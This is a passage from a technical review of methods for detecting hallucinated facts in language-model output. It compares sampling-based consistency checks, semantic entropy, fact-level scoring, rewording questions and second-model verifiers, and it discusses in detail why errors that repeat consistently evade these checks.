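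SelfCheck-Prompt beats GPT-3's own token probabilities on both tasks, so repeated answers seem to contain information that single-token probabilities don't. In the last row, the judge reads the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the samples. This makes almost no difference on the first task, where guessing already scores 0.730, but it makes a large difference on the second. Twenty samples therefore replace a source less well when the passages are not completely invented.

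### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores one answer against the samples, whereas semantic entropy measures how widely the samples vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on more tasks and extended it to paragraphs.

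For a short question, the program draws ten answers at temperature 1 and groups them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. The program takes the answers in turn, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for these comparisons and included the question in the prompt. "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

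If *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the question is when Argentina last won the World Cup, and seven answers give 2022 in various wordings, two give 2006 and one gives 2014. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

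A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Other splits of ten answers give these values:

| Answers in each group | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

This version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete, needs only the text of the answers. Their standard version weights each answer by the probabilities of its tokens, and the two performed about equally well.

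Entropy gives one score for the question, not a separate score for each answer. With a 7, 2, 1 split, that score is 0.80 whether the user received 2022 or 2014, while a SelfCheckGPT-style score would be 0.3 for 2022 and 0.9 for 2014. Entropy also rates the 7, 2, 1 split as more uncertain than the 5, 5 split, although the leading answer is more dominant in the first.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with six open models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. Showing the model its own answers and asking whether the best one was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.687.

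Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model gave the correct date, 1 October 1998, in some answers and only the year in others. The program put the two kinds of answer in separate groups, because a year does not entail a full date, and so wrongly classified the answer as a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, and they warn that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", for instance because of a common misconception in the training data. If all ten answers repeat the same mistake, the entropy is zero. Their tests counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including these systematic mistakes, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations.

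### Semantic entropy for paragraphs

Sampling a whole paragraph again creates variation that has nothing to do with facts. Farquhar and colleagues found that a regenerated sentence of a biography might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. Their solution was to split the paragraph into claims and ask about each one:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph, each as a separate sentence.
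2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, in two batches of three. The prompt includes the text before the claim, rules out yes-or-no questions, and forbids using the claim's specific facts in the question.
3. The original model answers each question three times in as few words as possible. This prompt contains the user's question and the text before the claim.
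4. A small entailment classifier groups the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, and the program calculates the entropy of the four.
5. The program averages the six entropies to get a score for the claim.

The grouping rule is looser here than for short questions. The program groups two answers together if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so the program sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided".

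This procedure resembles ConFactCheck, which also splits an answer, writes questions and regenerates the facts. So for paragraphs, the two camps mostly disagree about how many questions and answers each fact needs, and how varied the answers should be.

With only four items to group, each question can produce just five entropy values. A 3-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.56 whether the three new answers agree with one another and contradict the original claim, or two of them support the claim and the third differs. The first case is much stronger evidence against the claim, and a low-temperature repeat would probably flag it. Averaging over six questions helps only if the other questions produce different splits.

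Farquhar and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without showing it the regenerated answers first. Asking with the regenerated answers did slightly better than semantic entropy once the user discarded more than a fifth of the claims, but with only 45 false claims, that small difference could be chance. Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of error, since some questions missed the point of the claim.

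### Scoring single facts across samples

*FactSelfCheck*, which Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues published in the proceedings of a March 2026 conference in Rabat, keeps SelfCheckGPT's samples but scores smaller units, individual facts. Each fact is a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model first lists the entities and relations in the answer, then uses these lists to turn each sentence into triples.

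In the text version, an LLM judge reads each of the 20 samples and decides whether it supports the triple. The fact's score is the share of samples that don't support it. Another version, which takes less compute, extracts triples from every sample, using the same lists so that the names match, and counts the samples that lack the exact triple.

One of GPT-3's WikiBio passages begins by describing Kenan Hasagić as a Bosnian professional footballer, born on 28 April 1988, who plays as a midfielder for Željezničar. He is actually a goalkeeper born on 1 February 1980 who, according to the reference biography, plays for Balıkesirspor. SelfCheckGPT gives the whole sentence the maximum score of 1.0. FactSelfCheck scores five of the sentence's facts separately, which is more informative.

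| Fact | True or false | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | True | 0.00 |
| Professional footballer | True | 0.20 |
| Midfielder | False | 0.55 |
| Plays for Željezničar | False | 0.85 |
| Born 28 April 1988 | False | 1.00 |

A single repeat can miss a false claim. If all 20 verdicts were valid, the midfielder score means that nine samples supported the false position, so one random repeat would have confirmed it 45% of the time.

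*FactSelfCheck* gives each sentence the score of its most suspect fact. On WikiBio, its text version had an AUC-PR of 0.925, slightly below SelfCheck-Prompt's 0.936 with the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. On FavaMultiSamples, a second dataset with more varied topics, its exact-triple version scored 0.485, compared with 0.469 for SelfCheck-Prompt and 0.217 for guessing. Sawczyn and colleagues found that a different version did best on each dataset, which makes it hard to choose one in advance.

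For single facts in WikiBio, the text version of FactSelfCheck scored 0.934 and SelfCheck-Prompt scored 0.862. The comparison favours FactSelfCheck because SelfCheck-Prompt scores only sentences, so each fact was given the average score of the sentences containing it. The labels are also less reliable than human ones. GPT-4o assigned them by comparing each of the 5,488 facts with the person's Wikipedia biography, so a true fact missing from the biography could count as false.

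With a threshold of 0.3, FactSelfCheck flagged 95% of the false facts but also 47% of the true ones. SelfCheck-Prompt, with a threshold of 0.75, flagged a similar share of the false facts and 68% of the true ones. Sawczyn and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on this dataset, so results on new text would probably be worse.

They then tested whether the flags help with correction by having GPT-4o correct the biographies with no guidance, with a list of suspect sentences, or with a list of suspect facts. After correction, 23% of sentences were factual with no guidance, 25% with suspect sentences and 31% with suspect facts. The relative gains over no guidance, calculated before rounding, were 10.6% and 35.5%. Pointing to exact facts clearly helped, but 64% of the sentences were still wrong, because GPT-4o had to supply the right facts from memory.

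### How many samples are enough

An idealised case shows why a few samples may be enough. Suppose a model repeats every true fact in 90% of samples and every false fact in 50%, and the judge makes no mistakes. The table gives the resulting AUROC, with ties counting as half.

| Samples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 20 | above 0.99 |

Most of the gain comes from the first five samples. Sampling helps only because the model repeats true and false facts at different rates. If it repeated both equally often, the AUROC would be 0.5 with any number of samples.

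Published results also show smaller gains after the first few samples. Manakul and colleagues found a correlation between passage scores and human ratings of 0.765 with four samples and 0.783 with 20. On WikiBio, *FactSelfCheck* improved sharply up to five samples and only slowly after that. Farquhar and colleagues chose ten answers for short questions and three per question for paragraphs.

The WebQA test by Gupta and colleagues, in which SelfCheck-Prompt scored 0.54 with either five or 20 samples, is weaker evidence for using few samples than it appears. The three Phi-3 models in the same paper answered 46% to 50% of WebQA questions wrongly. If Llama's error rate was similar, guessing would score about 0.5. SelfCheck-Prompt would then have barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, leaving almost no difference for extra samples to sharpen.

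On FavaMultiSamples, detection of false sentences even got worse as the number of samples rose. Sawczyn and colleagues suggest that methods with few samples overestimate the risk of hallucination and that more samples make the scores more realistic. That doesn't fully explain the drop, because AUC-PR depends on the order of the scores, and lowering them all by the same amount wouldn't change the order. The drop shows that users should test different numbers of samples on the kind of text they plan to check.

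### How varied the samples should be

Samples drawn at a very low temperature would be nearly identical, so some variation is essential. *HACK* (2025) compared temperatures of 0.5 and 1 with Mistral models and found that more false answers looked certain at 0.5 than at 1. But more variation is not always better. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures between 0.3 and 1.2. Higher temperatures generally left fewer questions on which all the answers had the same meaning, but AUROC did not improve consistently, since some of the added variation was unrelated to hallucination.

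*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports AUROC at three temperatures for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Method | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |

SelfCheckGPT improves slightly with each step, while semantic entropy hardly changes. Within this range, temperature seems to matter less than having several samples.

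A harder problem is that a model's answers may vary little even when it is uncertain. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions sometimes give such similar answers, which makes semantic entropy misleadingly low. Most commercial chatbots have had this training.

A detector can also use both low-temperature and high-temperature answers. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) draws samples at several temperatures and suggests using the more varied ones only to estimate confidence in the low-temperature answers, which are more likely to be correct. SelfCheckGPT's original experiment has the same structure, with one answer at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1.

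### Errors caught and true facts flagged

In the running example, the three candidate answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose the original answers are random draws at temperature 1, and the checker flags an answer if more than 40% of a large number of samples disagree with it. Samples disagree with the three candidates 50%, 70% and 80% of the time, so the checker flags all three.

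| Which answer is true | One repeat at temperature 0 | Many samples at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The one at 0.50 | 100% of errors caught, 100% correct flags | 100% of errors caught, 50% correct flags |
| The one at 0.30 | 29% of errors caught, 40% correct flags | 100% of errors caught, 70% correct flags |
| None of them | 50% of errors caught, 100% correct flags | 100% of errors caught, 100% correct flags |

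Sampling catches every error in this example whether or not the model's top answer is true, but it also flags true answers that the model was unsure about. Neither approach catches a false answer that the model gives 96% of the time.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback on TriviaQA. Each model withheld its answer whenever its samples disagreed. The table gives percentages of all questions.

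| Model | Wrong answers, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0 → 11.3 | 77.0 → 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 → 6.9 | 67.1 → 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 → 2.1 | 79.9 → 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.5 → 1.7 | 55.5 → 14.8 |

Gemma lost about 0.3 correct answers for each wrong one it avoided, and Llama lost 1.7. Llama's result might be acceptable for a medical service, since it removed six out of seven wrong answers, but a general chatbot that withheld more than a quarter of its correct answers would annoy its users. A developer can flag doubtful answers instead of withholding them, but someone still has to review the flags.

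### Cost per answer

SelfCheckGPT and FactSelfCheck draw the same number of samples for texts of any length, but longer texts need more comparisons. Semantic entropy for paragraphs also needs more samples for longer texts, because it draws 18 new answers per claim. An average WikiBio passage has eight sentences and, by FactSelfCheck's count, 23 facts. The table applies each method's procedure to such a passage, treating every fact as one key fact or claim and leaving out calls to small specialised models.

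| Method | New answers | Other LLM calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFactCheck | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| FactSelfCheck, exact triples | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| SelfCheck-Prompt | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| Semantic entropy for paragraphs | 414 | 47 | 461 |
| FactSelfCheck, text version | 20 | 470 | 490 |

SelfCheck-Prompt makes 160 judge calls because it compares each of eight sentences with each of 20 samples. Generating the samples brings the total to 180 calls, which falls to 45 with five samples. SelfCheckGPT's entailment classifier, a small model, would replace all 160 judge calls, leaving only the 20 calls that generate the samples.

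Calls also differ in size. Each SelfCheckGPT sample is a full passage of about 185 tokens, so 20 of them total about 3,700 tokens, while ConFactCheck's 23 answers are a few words each. On long texts, asking one targeted question per fact therefore still takes clearly less compute than SelfCheck-Prompt, even though it draws slightly more new answers.

Software can reduce the computation needed for sampling by reusing text that several samples share. *Decoding Memories* (2025) takes this approach and uses a temperature of 0.8 as a compromise, because a higher temperature is often better for revealing uncertainty but a lower one produces more repeated text to reuse.

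Drawing many samples still works on current commercial models whose vendors fix the temperature at 1, while regenerating an answer at low temperature does not. SelfCheckGPT and discrete semantic entropy are both usable at that setting, and neither needs token probabilities. However, if a model always reasons before answering, every sample may include another round of reasoning.

### A sampling check in NeMo Guardrails

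NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes one of these checks as a slight variation on SelfCheckGPT, for use when there are no supporting documents. By default, the check draws two extra responses to the user's question. A language model then receives them as context and judges whether the chatbot's original response agrees with them.

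The developer chooses which questions trigger the check. NVIDIA gives the example of questions about people, which it considers more prone to errors. In blocking mode, the chatbot replaces a suspect response with "I don't know the answer to that." In warning mode, it sends the response with a warning that the answer may not be accurate.

Two extra responses are far fewer than SelfCheckGPT's 20. If both must agree with the original, an answer the model gives half the time will pass 25% of the time, and an answer it gives 90% of the time will fail 19% of the time. The check also evaluates the whole response at once, so it doesn't identify which fact is suspect.

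NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports a test from 2023 and 2024 that used hand-picked questions, most with a false premise, such as "What is the capital of the moon?" It gives the percentage of questions that the chatbot either recognised as unanswerable or blocked.

| Model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0 | 70 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 65 | 90 |
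| gemini-1.0-pro | 60 | 80 |

These gains are large, but the models are old and the questions are unusually favourable to sampling. A model asked for the capital of the moon has no fact to remember and may well invent a different answer next time. Because most of the questions have no correct answer, the test doesn't measure how often the check blocks a true response.

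## The case for checking against something outside the model

Regenerating a fact once and sampling it many times both measure how stable a model's answer is. If the model has learned a falsehood, it repeats it consistently, and neither method detects the error.

Researchers who favour outside checks conclude that agreement between versions measures stability, not truth. They think a checker needs other evidence, such as a document, a second model, or at least a differently worded question. The strength of their case depends on how many errors recur across versions and whether the outside evidence contains the same errors.

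### Errors that repeat in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model gives consistently when asked the same question again. The researchers took a model's answer to each question at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

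They ran this test on nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions called SciQ. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors was self-consistent.

The low temperature makes the definition less strict than it sounds. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.82 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 that probability rises to about 0.95, and all 15 samples agree about half the time. At temperature 1 they would agree only 5% of the time. SelfCheckGPT, which samples at temperature 1, could therefore catch some of these self-consistent errors.

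Tan and colleagues then built two test sets, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only errors that vary, each with the same number of correct answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is wrong.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
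| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from the definition. If 15 samples all gave the same wrong answer, ten more at the same temperature will usually give it too, so the entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. No correct answer can score lower, so a correct answer can at best tie with a wrong one. Ties count as half, which caps the AUROC at about 0.5. It falls below 0.5 because some correct answers vary and therefore score higher than the wrong ones. If 92% of the correct answers also had zero entropy, for example, the AUROC would be 0.46.

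The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't use repeated samples, so they could have done well on self-consistent errors. All of them, even the probes, did worse on these errors, which seem to resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

A detector's overall score therefore depends on the mix of errors. If the correct answers are the same in both tests, the AUROC for a mixture is the weighted average of the two columns. Semantic entropy would then score 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.54 if four-fifths were. The detector could score lower on a more accurate model if a larger share of that model's errors were self-consistent.

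### Detector scores and stability

Ganesh and colleagues tested more directly what detectors respond to. They computed four detection scores for 16 models, based on perplexity (how improbable the text is to the model), entropy, a text-similarity measure of surprise, and an adapted SelfCheckGPT. For each score, they took each model's average over correct answers and its average over incorrect ones, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across models. They ran the same test to compare answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed with answers that didn't.

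The table counts how many of the four scores showed a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

| Benchmark | Correct against incorrect | Stable against unstable |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

None of the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where most errors are persistent misconceptions. Three of them did on Med-HALT, where models often seem to guess, probably because an answer that changes when regenerated is more likely to be wrong there.

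Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors track consistency rather than correctness. The TruthfulQA row supports this well, the other two rows less so. On Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the SelfCheckGPT score followed correctness (p = 0.001) more clearly than consistency (p = 0.058). The test also compares averages, so, as the paper acknowledges, a score that fails it might still rank individual answers usefully.

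### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

A model can make a stable error on a question it is also able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model answered correctly every time, both at temperature 0 and in random samples. They then put an ordinary-looking passage before the question. One passage was a child's request for help with a school project. The other described two students taking a hard test and contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes. With these passages added, the model got some of the questions wrong.

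The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the confident side of the threshold. Models trained to follow instructions did worse. With the child's passage, about a fifth of the errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

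Any threshold puts some errors on the wrong side when the two groups overlap, so the 10% to 40% could in principle be noise. Simhi and colleagues checked this by comparing the confident errors under the two passages, and found that the same facts tended to produce them. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the errors that were confident under either passage were confident under both, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

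The follow-up paper, *HACK*, tested whether the right answer was present in the model by adjusting its activations to push it towards true statements. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the model could otherwise recall and less than 8% of the errors on facts it couldn't.

These results count more against repeating the same prompt than against asking a new question. If the child's passage makes the model confidently wrong, 20 samples with that passage will mostly repeat the error. A short question without the passage should get the right answer, because the researchers selected facts that the model answered correctly when asked that way. ConFactCheck could therefore catch errors of this kind that SelfCheckGPT misses. It could not catch falsehoods that a model gives however the question is worded, which Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded.

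### Consistent errors in GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Most of the models above are small and old. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are much closer to today's leading models. They used 800 questions from financial exams and a set of calculations over company tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind of change.

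A consistency score of 1 means the original answer and the answers to all the variants agree. The researchers classed scores of 0.8 or more as high. The counts cover every combination of question, change and experimental set-up.

| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent. In 77.7% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The share of errors that were highly consistent ranged from 48% on the easiest exam to 83% on the calculations, where the model had to write a number instead of choosing an option.

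The paper also presents the result as robust because the rate of consistent errors barely changes for thresholds between 0.6 and 1, but this mostly follows from how the score is calculated. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to its maximum. With one original and three variants, four matching answers score 1, and three matching answers score 0.59. No multiple-choice item can score between those values, so moving the threshold there should change almost nothing. By the same formula, a score of 0.8 already requires four matching answers, and the paper doesn't explain why only 77.7% then count as identical. Neither point affects the 60% figure.

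Defenders of consistency checks can point to the same table. About 90% of all answers were highly consistent. If consistency were unrelated to truth, about 90% of the errors would have been in that group too, but only 60% were. The odds of an error were 8.2 times as high for low-consistency answers. Discarding those answers would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

The check has a recall of 40% and a precision of 34%, compared with about 10% and 9% for flagging a random tenth of the answers. The check is useful for deciding what an editor should read first, but it is a poor basis for certifying the unflagged answers, since they contain more than half of the errors.

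The benefit can also be much smaller. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from a mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four options each. High consistency here means that at least 80% of the samples for a question had the same answer.

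| Model and questions | Wrong overall | Wrong when highly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, GPQA | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 52% | 48% |

High consistency goes with about a third fewer errors in the first two rows but only 8% fewer in the last. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself so often, on 77% of the GPQA questions, that agreement was little help in judging any one answer. The 48% also reflects how hard the questions are, many of which require reasoning instead of recall, so a user checking names and dates shouldn't expect half of the matches to be false.

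Ding doesn't recommend abandoning agreement, which correlated positively, though weakly, with correctness for every model and question set. A program that stopped sampling once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

In another experiment, Ding found that some of this stability came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Fifty samples can agree because they share the same prompt, so a natural remedy is to vary the prompt.

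### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 is asked whether 3691 is a prime number. It answers no, adding that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and answers no again when the question is repeated. But it correctly answers yes when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

SAC3 turns this into a procedure:

1. A language model writes ten questions with the same meaning as the original and removes any that fail a second check for equivalence.
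2. The original model answers each one.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer, as a pair, with the original question and answer. It has to compare pairs because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another.
4. The program scores each matching pair 0 and each mismatch 1, and averages the scores.

The full version also sends the questions to a second model, called the verifier, and adds its mismatches to the total with a weight the user chooses. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for GPT-3.5's answers, with Guanaco, a 33-billion-parameter model, as the verifier. The last column combines all the checks.

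| Questions | Same question, ten samples | Reworded questions | Reworded, verifier only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 74.2 | 81.3 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| NQ-Open | 70.5 | 77.2 | 72.7 | 77.2 |

Rewording added about seven points on each set. The verifier added more on HotpotQA, where it outperformed GPT-3.5, but lowered the score on NQ-Open, where GPT-3.5 was competitive.

The paper's most striking result, a rise in AUROC from 65.9 to 99.4 after questions about prime numbers were reworded, is weaker than it looks. Every number in the set was prime, so a model that tended to answer "yes" to the reworded questions would score as well as one that could recognise primes. The researchers also wrote the false answers to a template, which may make them easier to detect than errors the model makes on its own.

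The verifier failed badly on questions about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The test used only false answers and a fixed threshold. Asking GPT-3.5 reworded questions caught 97% of the false answers, while the verifier, Guanaco, caught 46% and a smaller verifier, Falcon 7B, caught 21%. Both verifiers often declined to answer because they lacked information. Even a verifier with independent errors is of little use on facts it doesn't know.

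When Gupta and colleagues compared SAC3 with ConFactCheck, they used only the rewording part of SAC3, with only two reworded questions per answer. Their low scores for SAC3 therefore don't measure how well the full method works.

Rewording may also help less with newer models. In the financial study, GPT 5.5 gave a consistent wrong answer across paraphrased questions in 5.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 6.4%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the question the same and varied only the reasoning instructions, the rates were 4.9% and 5.0%. With translation, they were 4.0% and 4.3%. The mix of questions may differ a little between these tests, but the results don't suggest that paraphrasing exposes many of the errors that simple repetition misses.

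### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues' remedy uses a second model without asking it to answer the question. The program gives the verifier the question and the original answer, and records its activations at the last token. A small neural network, trained on examples with known labels, turns those activations into an error score. The program combines this score with one from a probe on the original model:

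score = (1 − λ) × *s*₁ + λ × *s*₂

Here *s*₁ comes from the original model, *s*₂ comes from the verifier, and λ sets the verifier's weight. The researchers chose the λ that worked best on a separate set of examples. The verifier reads the text once, so the check is much faster than SAC3's repeated generation.

Adding the verifier raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question. When they were trained on one question set and tested on the other, which is closer to real use, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10. In this second setting, AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

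Tan and colleagues also compared verifiers, using self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5 7B itself scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier alone | Combined | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The paper recommends a larger verifier from a different family, but the table shows that size matters more than family. Changing family improves the combined score by about 0.01, while moving from 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion improves it by about 0.03. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best setting does not use the original model at all.

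If the user relies on the verifier alone, only the verifier needs open weights, so a company could check a commercial chatbot's answers this way. It would still need labelled examples for training, which neither ConFactCheck nor SelfCheckGPT requires. The benefit of a larger verifier is also hard to get when the chatbot is already one of the most capable models available.

### Whether two models make the same mistakes

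A second model is useful if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. The evidence on whether models share errors looks contradictory. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. But in the financial study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, 3.54 times the 44.92 the researchers expected if the models failed independently.

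The two figures differ partly because one is a share and the other is a ratio, and a low overlap can still be far above chance. For example, if Llama made consistent errors on 2% of all questions, the expected overlap under independence would be at most 2%, and the 9.6% overlap would be nearly five times that.

The two studies probably also found different amounts of overlap. The financial comparison covered 4,264 items. If each model made consistent errors at its overall rate of about 5%, each made roughly 215, and the 159 they shared are about three-quarters of that. At those rates, chance alone would produce only about 11 shared consistent errors. The published figure of 44.92 looks more like a prediction for shared errors of any kind, of which the models had 282, so the ratio of 3.54 may understate the dependence.

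Several features of the studies could explain the gap:

- Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5 14B and probably knows many facts that Qwen doesn't. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed at similar levels.
- Tan and colleagues counted an overlap only if both models made the same error. The financial count includes every item on which both were consistently wrong, and a checker that compared their answers would still notice if they differed.
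- Trivia and science questions with free-form answers have many possible wrong answers. Most of the financial questions had a few fixed options.
- A mistake in the answer key looks like a shared consistent error, because two models that are both right will both be marked wrong. Ding found some GPQA questions that appeared to have this problem.

It helps to split the risk into two probabilities. A second model confirms a false answer only if it is also wrong and picks the same wrong answer:

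P(confirms a false answer) = P(second is wrong | first is wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the last term in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

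Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures, so pairing two leading models is a poor way to get independent errors. But the 60% figure may overstate the problem for names and dates in ordinary text, because test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and models that are uncertain tend to pick the most plausible one.

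Ding's small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models gives a rough idea of how often a second model repeats the first model's wrong answers. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and gave the same wrong answer on six. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1 on ten. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 wrong, as it did on GPQA generally, Opus would have repeated about a quarter of its errors and the other two about 40% each, and comparing the answers would have exposed the rest.

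Most of the answers the two models shared were confident, so sampling each model more often wouldn't have helped much. The sample is tiny, though, and the excess over chance for Opus was not statistically significant.

| Study | Questions | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Free-form trivia and science | Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B | Llama repeated 9.6% of Qwen's consistent errors |
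| Zhang and colleagues | Financial exams and calculations | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 159 shared consistent errors, 45 expected |
| Kim and colleagues | General multiple choice | 71 models in pairs | Same wrong option in 60% of joint errors, 33% by chance |
| Ding | Graduate-level multiple choice | GPT-4.1 and three Claude models | Same wrong option in 50% to 71% of joint errors |
| Gupta and colleagues | Free-form factual questions | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Swapping the checker changed AUC-PR by −0.03 to +0.01 |

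The last row is the only direct test of a second model within ConFactCheck, and it showed almost no gain. Llama and Qwen may still make different mistakes. A second model of similar size catches some of the first one's persistent errors, but it also gets other facts wrong and so flags true answers that the first model got right. These effects may have cancelled out. The original answers were also sampled at temperature 1, so many of their errors were probably unstable, and the first model could catch those without help. A larger checker, or a test limited to self-consistent errors, might have given a different result.

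### Looking the fact up

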